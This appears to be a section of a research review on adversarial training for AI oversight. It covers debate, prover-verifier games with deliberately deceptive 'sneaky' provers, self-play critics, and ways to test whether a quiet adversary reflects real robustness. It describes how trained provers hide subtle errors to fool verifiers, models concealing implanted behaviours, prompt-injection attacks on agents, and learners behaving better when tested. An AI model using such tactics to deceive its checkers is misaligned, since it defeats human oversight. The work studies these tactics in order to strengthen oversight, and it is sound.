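In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate. The task was to answer questions about passages often several thousand words long. A larger model acted as the oracle and judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned after every round from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's verdicts. The prover learned by GRPO after every fifth round.

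Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou say that this failure doesn't refute the protocol, but they also call the failure structural and not just a result of small models. Their evidence supports the first statement better. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had barely changed. It had about 20 updates, with at most 100 rounds for the smallest model. Because the prover hadn't learned to exploit the estimator, the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would have stopped it from doing so. The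 oracle's rewards were also only weakly related to correctness, whereas the theory assumes a reliable judge. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, because training failed even without them.

The experiment does count against the idea that good incentives are enough. The theory covers which strategies win, but not how a model that can't yet break a claim into sensible parts will learn to. Guan and Hou recommend working in stages. A developer would first check that the oracle gives consistent verdicts, then collect coherent subclaims, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. The prover would start training only after that, at first against a frozen estimator, and finally both would train together.

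### Whether the critic should keep learning

A fixed critic has frozen weights, but it still writes a new critique of each new solution. The question is whether it also needs to learn from its results while the proposer learns.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic needs to be trained alongside the prover. In their preliminary experiments with frozen critics, training went no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest this is because a prover trained hard against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together are such a source. Prover-estimator debate also supports training the critic, since its guarantee against a dishonest prover relies on an estimator that responds to that particular prover.

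Arcadia Alignment's results favour the fixed critic, which brought nearly all of the measurable benefit. A learning critic can also get worse at its job, as the spurious critiques showed, and training it takes more compute. When Kenton and colleagues trained both players, they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions.

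Neither result is decisive. The frozen critics were models accessed through an API, and Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them. The critics may have failed because they were poor ones for this judge, in which case a better fixed critic might have worked. Arcadia Alignment applied far less pressure than a full training run would. Both findings could be true if a fixed critic is good enough at first but becomes less useful once the proposer has learned which errors it misses.

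A learning critic might also choose to hold back. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

Instead of training the critic, a developer could sample several critiques from a fixed critic and average the judge's scores, which takes fewer resources. In a follow-up, a member of Arcadia Alignment's project either averaged the judge's scores over all the extra critiques or kept only the most damaging one. Averaging accounted for most of the improvement. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming questions with rebuttals. Averaging also makes the reward less likely to depend on one critique that happens to be persuasive.

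A direct test of whether training the critic helps would start several runs from the same model, with the same judge and the same amount of computing power. One would use a frozen copy of the model as critic, another would average several critiques from that copy, and a third would train the critic along with the proposer. The runs should continue well past the point where accuracy peaks with the judge alone, because a trained critic should outperform the frozen one only after the proposer has begun to evade the frozen one.

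## Setting up prover-verifier training so that the deceptive prover stays informative

Unlike a debate critic, the sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game can't win by getting a correct solution rejected, because an answer key determines whether its solution is wrong. It does best by getting the verifier to accept a solution with a real error. But the verifier may still learn nothing useful from a real error, for example if the solution's layout gives it away. Because the method needs an answer key, Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect, which probably includes much of the work that people find hard to check.

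### Completeness and soundness

Anil and colleagues borrow two standards from the theory of proofs. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is the right answer. It is *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false "yes". A verifier can meet only the first standard by accepting everything, or only the second by rejecting everything.

In one prover-verifier experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. If there was a blue plus, the prover learned to give its position. If there wasn't, the prover gave the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

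They also trained a verifier with a prover that always argued for the right answer, so training never rewarded the verifier for checking anything. When they froze this verifier and trained a new prover to deceive it, it accepted every false claim. The verifier from the adversarial game accepted none in the same test, and almost none when they optimised the messages directly.

Soundness is a claim about every possible prover, but experiments can test only a few. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test on difficult science questions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet succeeded in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 when the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence. The difference could easily be chance, and the paper says that these rates don't cover every prover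 that adapts to the verifier. In both cases, Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained against this verifier.

### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues found that the order of play determines whether the game has useful equilibria. The verifier and the prover each choose a set of weights once as their strategy, and the problem appears before, between or after these choices.

If the verifier knows the problem before it chooses its strategy, it can choose to always give that problem's answer. It then doesn't need a proof and doesn't learn how to check one.

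If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Its loss is −log q, averaged over all problems, where q is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the right answers are "yes". If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best reply is always 50%, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the messages reveal the right answer, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 99% when it is right and 1% when it is wrong. The prover's average loss is then about 2.31, because −log q is large when the verifier confidently rejects "yes". Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

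If the verifier commits to a checking procedure first, the prover can get a "yes" only by supplying what that procedure requires. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as such a protocol exists and the problem appears after the verifier has chosen. When both players choose at once, those protocols are still equilibria, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

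Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this theorem depends on restricting the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, for some problems an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, nor a valid proof system an equilibrium. They restore the connection by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by scoring both players on the worst case instead of the average. The scoring change matters in practice because a verifier that one program in a thousand can fool has an excellent average score, but anyone who finds that program can fool it repeatedly. Training on the worst case is difficult, though, and they don't attempt it directly in their own experiments with language models.

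### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues approximate the version in which the verifier moves first. Both players are models from the GPT-4 family, and the problems are grade-school mathematics. The verifier and the prover train on separate halves of the problems. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its initial weights and trains on solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. It learns to give a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one to the same problem.
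2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover, also starting from its initial weights, trains by reinforcement learning. The prover's instructions tell it whether to be helpful or sneaky.
3. Training stops after a set number of steps or, in some runs, when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their initial weights.

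Only the data carry over from one round to the next. This makes the rounds easy to compare, since a sneaky prover that needs more steps to succeed must be facing a verifier that is harder to fool. In the main runs, the sneaky prover needed more steps each round. But the two roles share weights, so the helpful role might have slowed the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were only sneaky, using three different rewards, and these also took longer to beat verifiers from later rounds.

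The errors also became subtler. In a solution from the first round, the sneaky prover adds 45 and 90 and gets 110. In one from a later round, it calculates that covering 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon takes 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution is correct. GPT-4 graded short portions of such solutions, and over the rounds the average portion improved while the worst stayed bad. A useful adversary should produce solutions like these, because the verifier can no longer reject them for being generally incoherent.

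Training a verifier only on its correct verdicts can reinforce its bias. Hammond and Adam-Day had a verifier judge whether Python programs contained a bug, and after each round they fine-tuned it only on the exchanges it had judged correctly. In two set-ups, debate and a verifier working alone, the verifier accepted few programs at first. Most of its correct verdicts were therefore rejections, and training on these made it accept even fewer. To counter this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in a share of the exchanges, and reduced that share over time. This improved the worst-case results of every protocol they tested, although average accuracy rose for some and fell for others.

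### Four solutions under two rewards

The prover's reward has to combine whether the solution fits the role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) with how convincing it is. Kirchner and colleagues compared two ways to do this.

The *signed relative convincingness* reward (SRC) starts from V′, the verifier's score V minus the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. The reward is

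- V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role,
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role,
- −1 if V′ is zero or less.

The *correctness-gated convincingness* reward (CGC) is simpler. It equals V if the solution suits the role and −2 otherwise, which is lower than almost any score the verifier gives.

The table applies both rewards to four invented solutions, whose average score is 0.5.

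| Solution | V | V′ | Sneaky, SRC | Sneaky, CGC | Helpful, SRC | Helpful, CGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, incorrect | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| B, correct | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C, incorrect | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| D, correct | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

SRC and CGC both rank A highest for the sneaky prover and B highest for the helpful one. They differ on C, which is wrong but unconvincing. In the sneaky role, the four rewards average −0.25 under SRC and −0.5 under CGC. If training compares each solution's reward with that average, it makes C less likely under SRC and more likely under CGC. A sneaky prover trained with CGC can therefore improve its reward by being wrong without being convincing.

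SRC worked better than CGC, although the theory favours CGC. Kirchner and colleagues prove their own version of the verifier-first theorem, which assumes that any solution that suits the prover's role earns more than any that doesn't. SRC violates this assumption because the sneaky prover earns more for B than for C. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its solutions became convincing only slowly, much as one would expect from solution C. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3, and began to rise only from round 5.

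This comparison isn't quite fair to CGC. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for SRC and reused it for CGC, and they say CGC might need more rounds. SRC may also be the better reward for training and CGC for testing, since they used CGC to attack verifiers they had trained with SRC.

### When the verifier learns style

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that CGC did worse because of separation, with the two roles drifting into styles that the verifier could recognise.

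Kirchner and colleagues looked for this by training a very small discriminator to classify solutions by which role had written them, and repeated the training for prover checkpoints 400 steps apart. They report the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the discriminator gives a higher "helpful" score to a randomly chosen helpful solution than to a randomly chosen sneaky one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three helpful solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sneaky ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the helpful solution scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.78.

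With SRC, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, it remained high throughout training.

In this test, a high AUC is a bad sign only if the discriminator is too small to check the solutions. A discriminator that could do the mathematics would separate the roles very well even if they wrote in exactly the same style, because one of them keeps getting the answers wrong. A developer working with harder problems would need to confirm that the discriminator can't check the solutions, for instance by testing whether it can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they all come from the same role.

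The evidence that separation causes the problem is also indirect, because the two rewards differ in several ways. A direct test would remove the difference in style and change nothing else. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control* comes closer to this by showing the sneaky prover the helpful solution before it writes its own, so that it can copy any feature of style. It reports that the resulting verifiers are more robust to stronger attackers they weren't trained against.

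### How much weaker the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, which they measured by its pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, and weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
| Between one thousandth and about one sixtieth | Helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover found it harder to succeed |
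| Equal | No gain in robustness over the rounds, and accurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow |

A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions. With the smallest verifier, the prover filled its answers with phrases about introducing useful notations and concepts, then turned the ages in the problem into dollars. More surprisingly, training also failed when the verifier was the same size as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

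Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no separately trained sneaky prover beat a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with one thousandth of that compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

A variant without roles showed a similar pattern. The prover maximized the verifier's score until it over-optimized and its accuracy collapsed, and its wrong solutions then went into the next verifier's training data. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained the most, while the full-sized and smallest verifiers gained less. So the advantage of a mid-sized verifier probably doesn't depend on having a sneaky role.

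The exact boundaries are less certain. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the data mixture only at the one-thousandth size and reused it for the others, so they can't rule out that better settings would have made training work at the smallest and largest sizes. They also used a single, fairly easy set of problems. For harder problems, the smallest verifier able to follow a solution would presumably need to be larger.

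### The price of checkable solutions

The helpful prover is supposed to become easier to check as the sneaky prover becomes harder to catch. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by giving people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They compared the helpful prover with one they had trained only to get the right answer. That prover became very accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People judged those solutions less accurately and more slowly than the untrained prover's.

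The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round. By the end they were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and many more of them were correct. This result comes from 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgements. The evidence that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to catch is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy.

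The helpful prover was also less accurate than the one trained only for correctness (about 60% versus 80%), a loss called the *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding it by training one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026), Kim and Lee first trained a solver based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then froze it. A second model, the translator, had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

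Giving the sneaky translator the correct answer helps it, because it can then avoid that answer without solving the problem. Showing it the solver's work also helps, because both roles then start from the same text, which may keep their styles from drifting apart. As in the original game, the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A prover trained in the ordinary way, with no separate solver, reached 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model.

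The first comparison shows less than it seems to, because the faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and a translator that copies answers can hardly lose accuracy. There is still a tax if its solutions didn't become easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test this on people. They report that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but their own example gives some reason to doubt that they became easier to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. In the last round, the faithful translator calculates 126 for today and then answers 168, without showing the addition that connects the two. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same solution but answers 126. A verifier can tell them apart only by supplying the missing step itself.

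Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a more general reason not to assume that short reasoning is easy to check. They gave weaker models the opening parts of 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. Several of the models with the most concise reasoning helped the weaker ones little, while some with long-winded reasoning helped them a lot. More accurate models also tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and one of the three most accurate models was the most helpful of all. A model can evidently be both accurate and legible, though training for accuracy alone doesn't ensure this.

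The 22.3% in the second comparison may exaggerate the tax. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, and that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped its training in round 4, when the sneaky prover still hadn't matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. Training a fresh adversary against the frozen verifier would have helped show whether the verifier had become sound or the sneaky prover was too weak.

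### Hiding an error in a single step

A verifier that scores whole solutions doesn't have to find the error. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), trains a critic to judge one step at a time. The critic is the learner, and its adversary is a sneaky generator that takes a correct step from a solution, chooses one of five types of error, and rewrites the step to contain it. The critic sees the problem, the solution so far and the new step, and says whether the step is correct. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

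An answer key covers final answers but not individual steps, so Chen and colleagues need another way to decide whether the generator has introduced an error. They let a language model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule keeps harmless changes out of the critic's training data, but it also discards any real error that the model sometimes notices and repairs. It could also admit a step that is mathematically sound but from which the model never reaches the right answer.

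The rule also mattered for the generator. After one round, 25.4% of its alterations passed. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising failed alterations, only 12.1% passed, and those fooled the critic less often.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a different reward for a similar game. The generator gets 1 for an error that fools the other model, 0 for an error that doesn't, and −1 for a correct step. A generator that never fools the other model can still learn to produce errors. It can't learn this from Chen and colleagues' reward, which penalizes a caught error as much as a failed attempt at one. But like CGC, this reward also gives the generator an incentive to produce unconvincing errors, so the separation test would be worth running on it.

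After one round of the game, Chen and colleagues' critic improved from 70.8% to 76.8% on ProcessBench, a collection of human-checked reasoning steps. Both players started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so this result doesn't fit well with Kirchner and colleagues' failure with players of equal size. However, the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues' critic writes out an analysis before its verdict, and it had already trained on human-labelled steps.

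In the second round, the generator fooled the current critic with only 13.2% of its valid errors. Training a critic on those contests and the first round's data nearly erased the gain, and the score fell to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then paired the same generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. A critic trained on that data scored 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a more even contest teaches more, though they also mention overfitting as a possible reason for the fall. The result fits what happens to a training signal when one side nearly always wins, but a success rate of 13% is far from disengagement. They also balanced the critic's training data equally between successes and failures, so a lack of failures alone can't explain a drop of almost five points. The errors that still fooled the stronger critic may have been unrepresentative. Perhaps more of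 them were mistakes by the validation rule, in which case the critic would have been learning from wrong labels. People could check a sample of those errors to see whether this happened.

Some developers avoid the problem by not training a deceiver. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adds noise to the evidence that a model has to answer from. The noise replaces a sneaky player that would make good evidence hard to use, and it takes less compute. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), a discriminator learns to detect errors in the steps of a model that is honestly trying to solve the problem. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained 7.3 points on a set of competition problems. Neither method has a deceiver that could stop trying to deceive, but noise doesn't search for the verifier's weaknesses, and an honest solver makes fewer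 errors for the discriminator to learn from as it improves.

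## Deciding whether a quiet adversary means success

More rounds of the same contest won't show whether a quiet adversary is facing a sound learner or has become too weak to find the remaining errors. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced AdvGame, notes that its defender is expected to resist the attacker it trained against. Among the better tests, it makes sense to start with replaying saved checkpoints, which needs no labels or further training. Planted errors and audit sets take people's time, and a fresh adversary needs its own training run.

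### Replaying the checkpoints

The cross-play matrix below is invented. It pits four attackers against four defenders, saved at the same four points in one run. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Attacker 2 | 60% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 45% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
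| Attacker 4 | 15% | 20% | 12% | 3% |

Attacker 1 beats defender 4 more than half the time, so the defender has lost a skill it had at its second checkpoint. The training log doesn't show this loss because it contains only the diagonal, which falls from 50% to 3% and looks like steady progress by the defender. The bottom row shows that attacker 4 does badly even against defender 1, which the other attackers beat about half the time, so its 3% against defender 4 is partly due to its own weakness. A better defender would have been the more likely explanation if attacker 4 had still beaten the old defenders easily and every attacker had failed against defender 4.

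Averages hide most of this. Defender 4 loses 21% of its rounds overall and defender 3 loses 16%, which looks like a small step back. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained simulated badminton players by self-play, prefers the full matrix to an average score for this reason. It used 200 rallies per cell. With 200 rounds, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the true rates behind the 50% and 55% in the top row could be equal.

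Playing every pairing of fifty checkpoints on each side would take half a million rounds at that rate. The most useful results are the newest learner's column and the newest adversary's row, which would take fewer than 20,000. The opponents should include much older checkpoints. In one run described in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), policies saved after the 37th checkpoint lost to those from the 20th to the 26th. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints would not have revealed this.

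Later adversaries can also show that an earlier one was quiet because it was weak. In the nine-round Go contest, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather badly against the KataGo versions they had trained against. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all of those versions even when they searched deeply, so the earlier results were not evidence that the versions were unusually robust. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three weaker adversaries had got stuck in local minima, where no small change to their strategy would have helped. *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly compares checkpoints of an attacker with checkpoints of its defenders.

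A bad cell in the matrix is good evidence of a fault if the judge is right, but a clean matrix is much weaker evidence that there are no faults, as the Go results showed.

### Planting errors

A critic that finds no errors may be unable to recognise them. A developer can test this by giving it work with known flaws and counting how many it finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) did this with bugs inserted into code, and found that two language-model critics caught many more than human contractors. Planted errors can also show which kinds a critic misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers. All the systems it tested struggled with omissions, and seven errors escaped every system.

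An attacker needs a different test, because the flaw has to be in the model it attacks. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An automated investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

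Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 language models to review hardware designs and used simulations to establish which designs worked. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger difference in a system that decides whether to withhold answers to database questions. The checks that relied on a model's judgement withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The 70% to 90% figure also overstates how well the checks detected planted errors, since the system was already withholding at least a third of those answers before the errors were added.

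An adversary that misses obvious planted errors is too weak for its silence to count as evidence of success. Finding those errors is less informative, because the adversary may still miss subtler ones.

### Auditing the judge

The adversary may also be finding errors and losing anyway, because the judge doesn't believe it. An audit set is a collection of work whose correctness the developer has established without the judge. The judge needs a separate score for correct and incorrect work, as three of Mahmud's reviewers show:

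| Reviewer | Buggy designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 would have looked like the best of the three on buggy designs alone, because it rejects most designs and so catches nearly every bug. Llama flagged 74% of the buggy designs but named the actual defect in only 41%, so a correct verdict doesn't show that a model found the bug. When Mahmud took five verdicts per design from each of three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and majority voting didn't improve accuracy.

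The audit set should include flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) told eight models that were checking solutions whether the final answer was correct. On solutions with wrong answers, this cut the models' miss rate by about three quarters. On flawed solutions with correct answers, the miss rate rose by about 8 percentage points, though the uncertainty interval included zero. A judge with access to the answer key could therefore do very well on solutions with wrong answers while missing most of the flawed solutions with correct answers.

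Errors in the answer key will cause some of the disagreements. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly buggy designs were correct and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, describes an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic answer checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most had been rejected over language, formatting or notation. Someone should check a sample of the disagreements before attributing them to the judge. Part of the sample should come from the current learner, since the errors that survive training may be harder to judge than its early ones.

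With these rates, a developer can work backwards from the critic's wins to the learner's errors. Let e be the share of solutions that contain an error, d the share of errors the critic identifies, j the share of valid objections the judge upholds, and f the share of correct solutions the judge wrongly rejects. The critic's win rate is then roughly

w = e·d·j + (1 − e)·f, so e = (w − f) / (d·j − f).

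Suppose the critic wins 2.2% of rounds. It identifies 80% of planted errors, the judge upholds 30% of valid objections, and the judge rejects 1% of correct solutions. The formula gives an error rate of about 5%, more than twice the critic's win rate. If the critic is only half as good at finding real errors as planted ones, the error rate is about 11%.

About two fifths of the critic's wins in this example are false, and that share grows as the learner improves. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested models on medical physics calculations, half of them with planted errors. Five recent models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. If one calculation in 1,000 were wrong, a 4% false-alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every error caught.

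### Training a fresh adversary

Saved adversaries and planted errors can't reveal a weakness that nobody has thought of, so the next test is to freeze the learner and train a new opponent against it. The quantity to estimate is exploitability. For a player π in a zero-sum game, it is

v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the score that perfect play guarantees, b(π) is the best response to π, and v is π's score against that response. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is zero if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses 0.25 per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Nothing does better than paper here, so this player's exploitability is 0.25.

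Nobody can calculate the best response to a large language model, but a developer can try to train one. If the learner is frozen, it behaves like a fixed part of the environment, so the developer can train an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. This gives only a lower bound on the learner's exploitability, because training may not find the best response. For example, an opponent that had learned to play rock would break even against the player above, so the estimated exploitability would be zero.

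*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how far such estimates can fall short, using poker strategies whose true exploitability could be calculated. Against a simple player who always calls, the trained exploiter found only 69% of the possible gain, while a simple search with a hand-written poker rule found 99%. Against a player who acted at random, the trained exploiter found 99% and the search 65%. It is therefore worth using different kinds of exploiters and taking the highest result, which is still a lower bound on the true exploitability.

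A fresh adversary can also fail for the same reason as the old one. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not one saved after 100,000. The later version was still weak, as its network alone lost to the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. Timbers and colleagues believe the exploiter never won a game to learn from. If a fresh adversary never wins, the developer should check whether it had any signal to learn from. One solution is to begin with an adversary that can already beat a weaker version of the learner, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

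The amount of training the adversary needs is also informative. If two learners both have a fatal weakness, the one that takes ten times as long to exploit is in some sense stronger. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers, for instance, needed more training steps against later verifiers. A similar measure is how much an exploiter wins after training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of a program trained to play Liar's Poker, the exploiters' reward dropped to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced checkpoints.

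Such comparisons are fair only if the starting weights, judge and amount of search are the same. Following Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, a fresh adversary won over 60% of its games against KataGo at a modest level of search after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. With more search, the fresh adversary stalled, whereas the original had quickly learned to win.

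A learner's results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of how it will do against an adversary that adapts. The KataGo network that had practised on ring positions never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the new network, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The adversary's win rate rose to 92%, with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

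*CoDeL* (2026) reports something similar for language-model agents that read text containing hidden malicious instructions. When the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, leaving the defender little to learn. When both sides trained, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The same kind of attacker trained against a frozen defender improved from 27.3% to 66.2%, which rules out a failed training method as the reason the attacker went quiet. But the frozen defender hadn't been through the ten rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how a fresh attacker would do against the defender that had.

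### What 300 failures can prove

As with repeated attacks on a single request, if a fresh adversary fails 300 independent times, its success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have had no complications in n operations use 3/n as the upper limit on their complication rate.

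The limit applies to that adversary, making that kind of attempt, with that judge. Another adversary might succeed half the time.

The attempts also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 300 attempts are 25 variations on each of 12 ideas, and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 88 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. An adversary whose attack diversity retention has fallen will usually have larger groups and higher correlations. And if it makes 300 attempts in a row, adjusting each to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as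 a single trial.

A failed campaign can be good evidence that the learner has no serious flaw if the adversary would probably have succeeded against a flawed one. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the learner has a serious flaw. Suppose also that campaigns succeed against 90% of flawed learners and, because the judge makes mistakes, appear to succeed against 10% of learners without a flaw. One failed campaign lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 10%. If campaigns succeeded against only 20% of flawed learners, the chance would fall only to 47%.

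Kaur therefore recommends a *positive control*, a model known to have the flaw, to measure how often the adversary finds it. Conmy and colleagues' models could serve as controls for some behaviours. The adversary will look better than it is if the control's flaw is unusually easy to find, or if the real learner behaves better when it recognises a test.

### When nobody knows the right answers

These tests are hardest to run where oversight matters most, on work that nobody can reliably mark. Some checks are still possible there. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for answers that can't all be right, such as a forecast that an event is more likely to happen by June than by the following December. A contradiction proves there is an error, but a learner that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

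Experts who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. If each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, in effect at random, then a third of the model's wrong answers will be ruled out. So if the experts rule out 10% of its answers, the model is probably wrong on about 30% of the questions.

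For some tasks, a person can check a small, random part of the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions a way to test the product of two large matrices without repeating the multiplication. Each run of the test exposes a wrong product with a probability of at least one half, so a wrong product passes five independent runs at most about 3% of the time. But if a person carries out each run properly only 98% of the time, at least one of the five runs will contain a mistake about 10% of the time, so a correct product could be rejected up to that often. More runs would let through fewer wrong products but reject more correct ones.

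Another model's disagreement can suggest where to look for errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger model did better.

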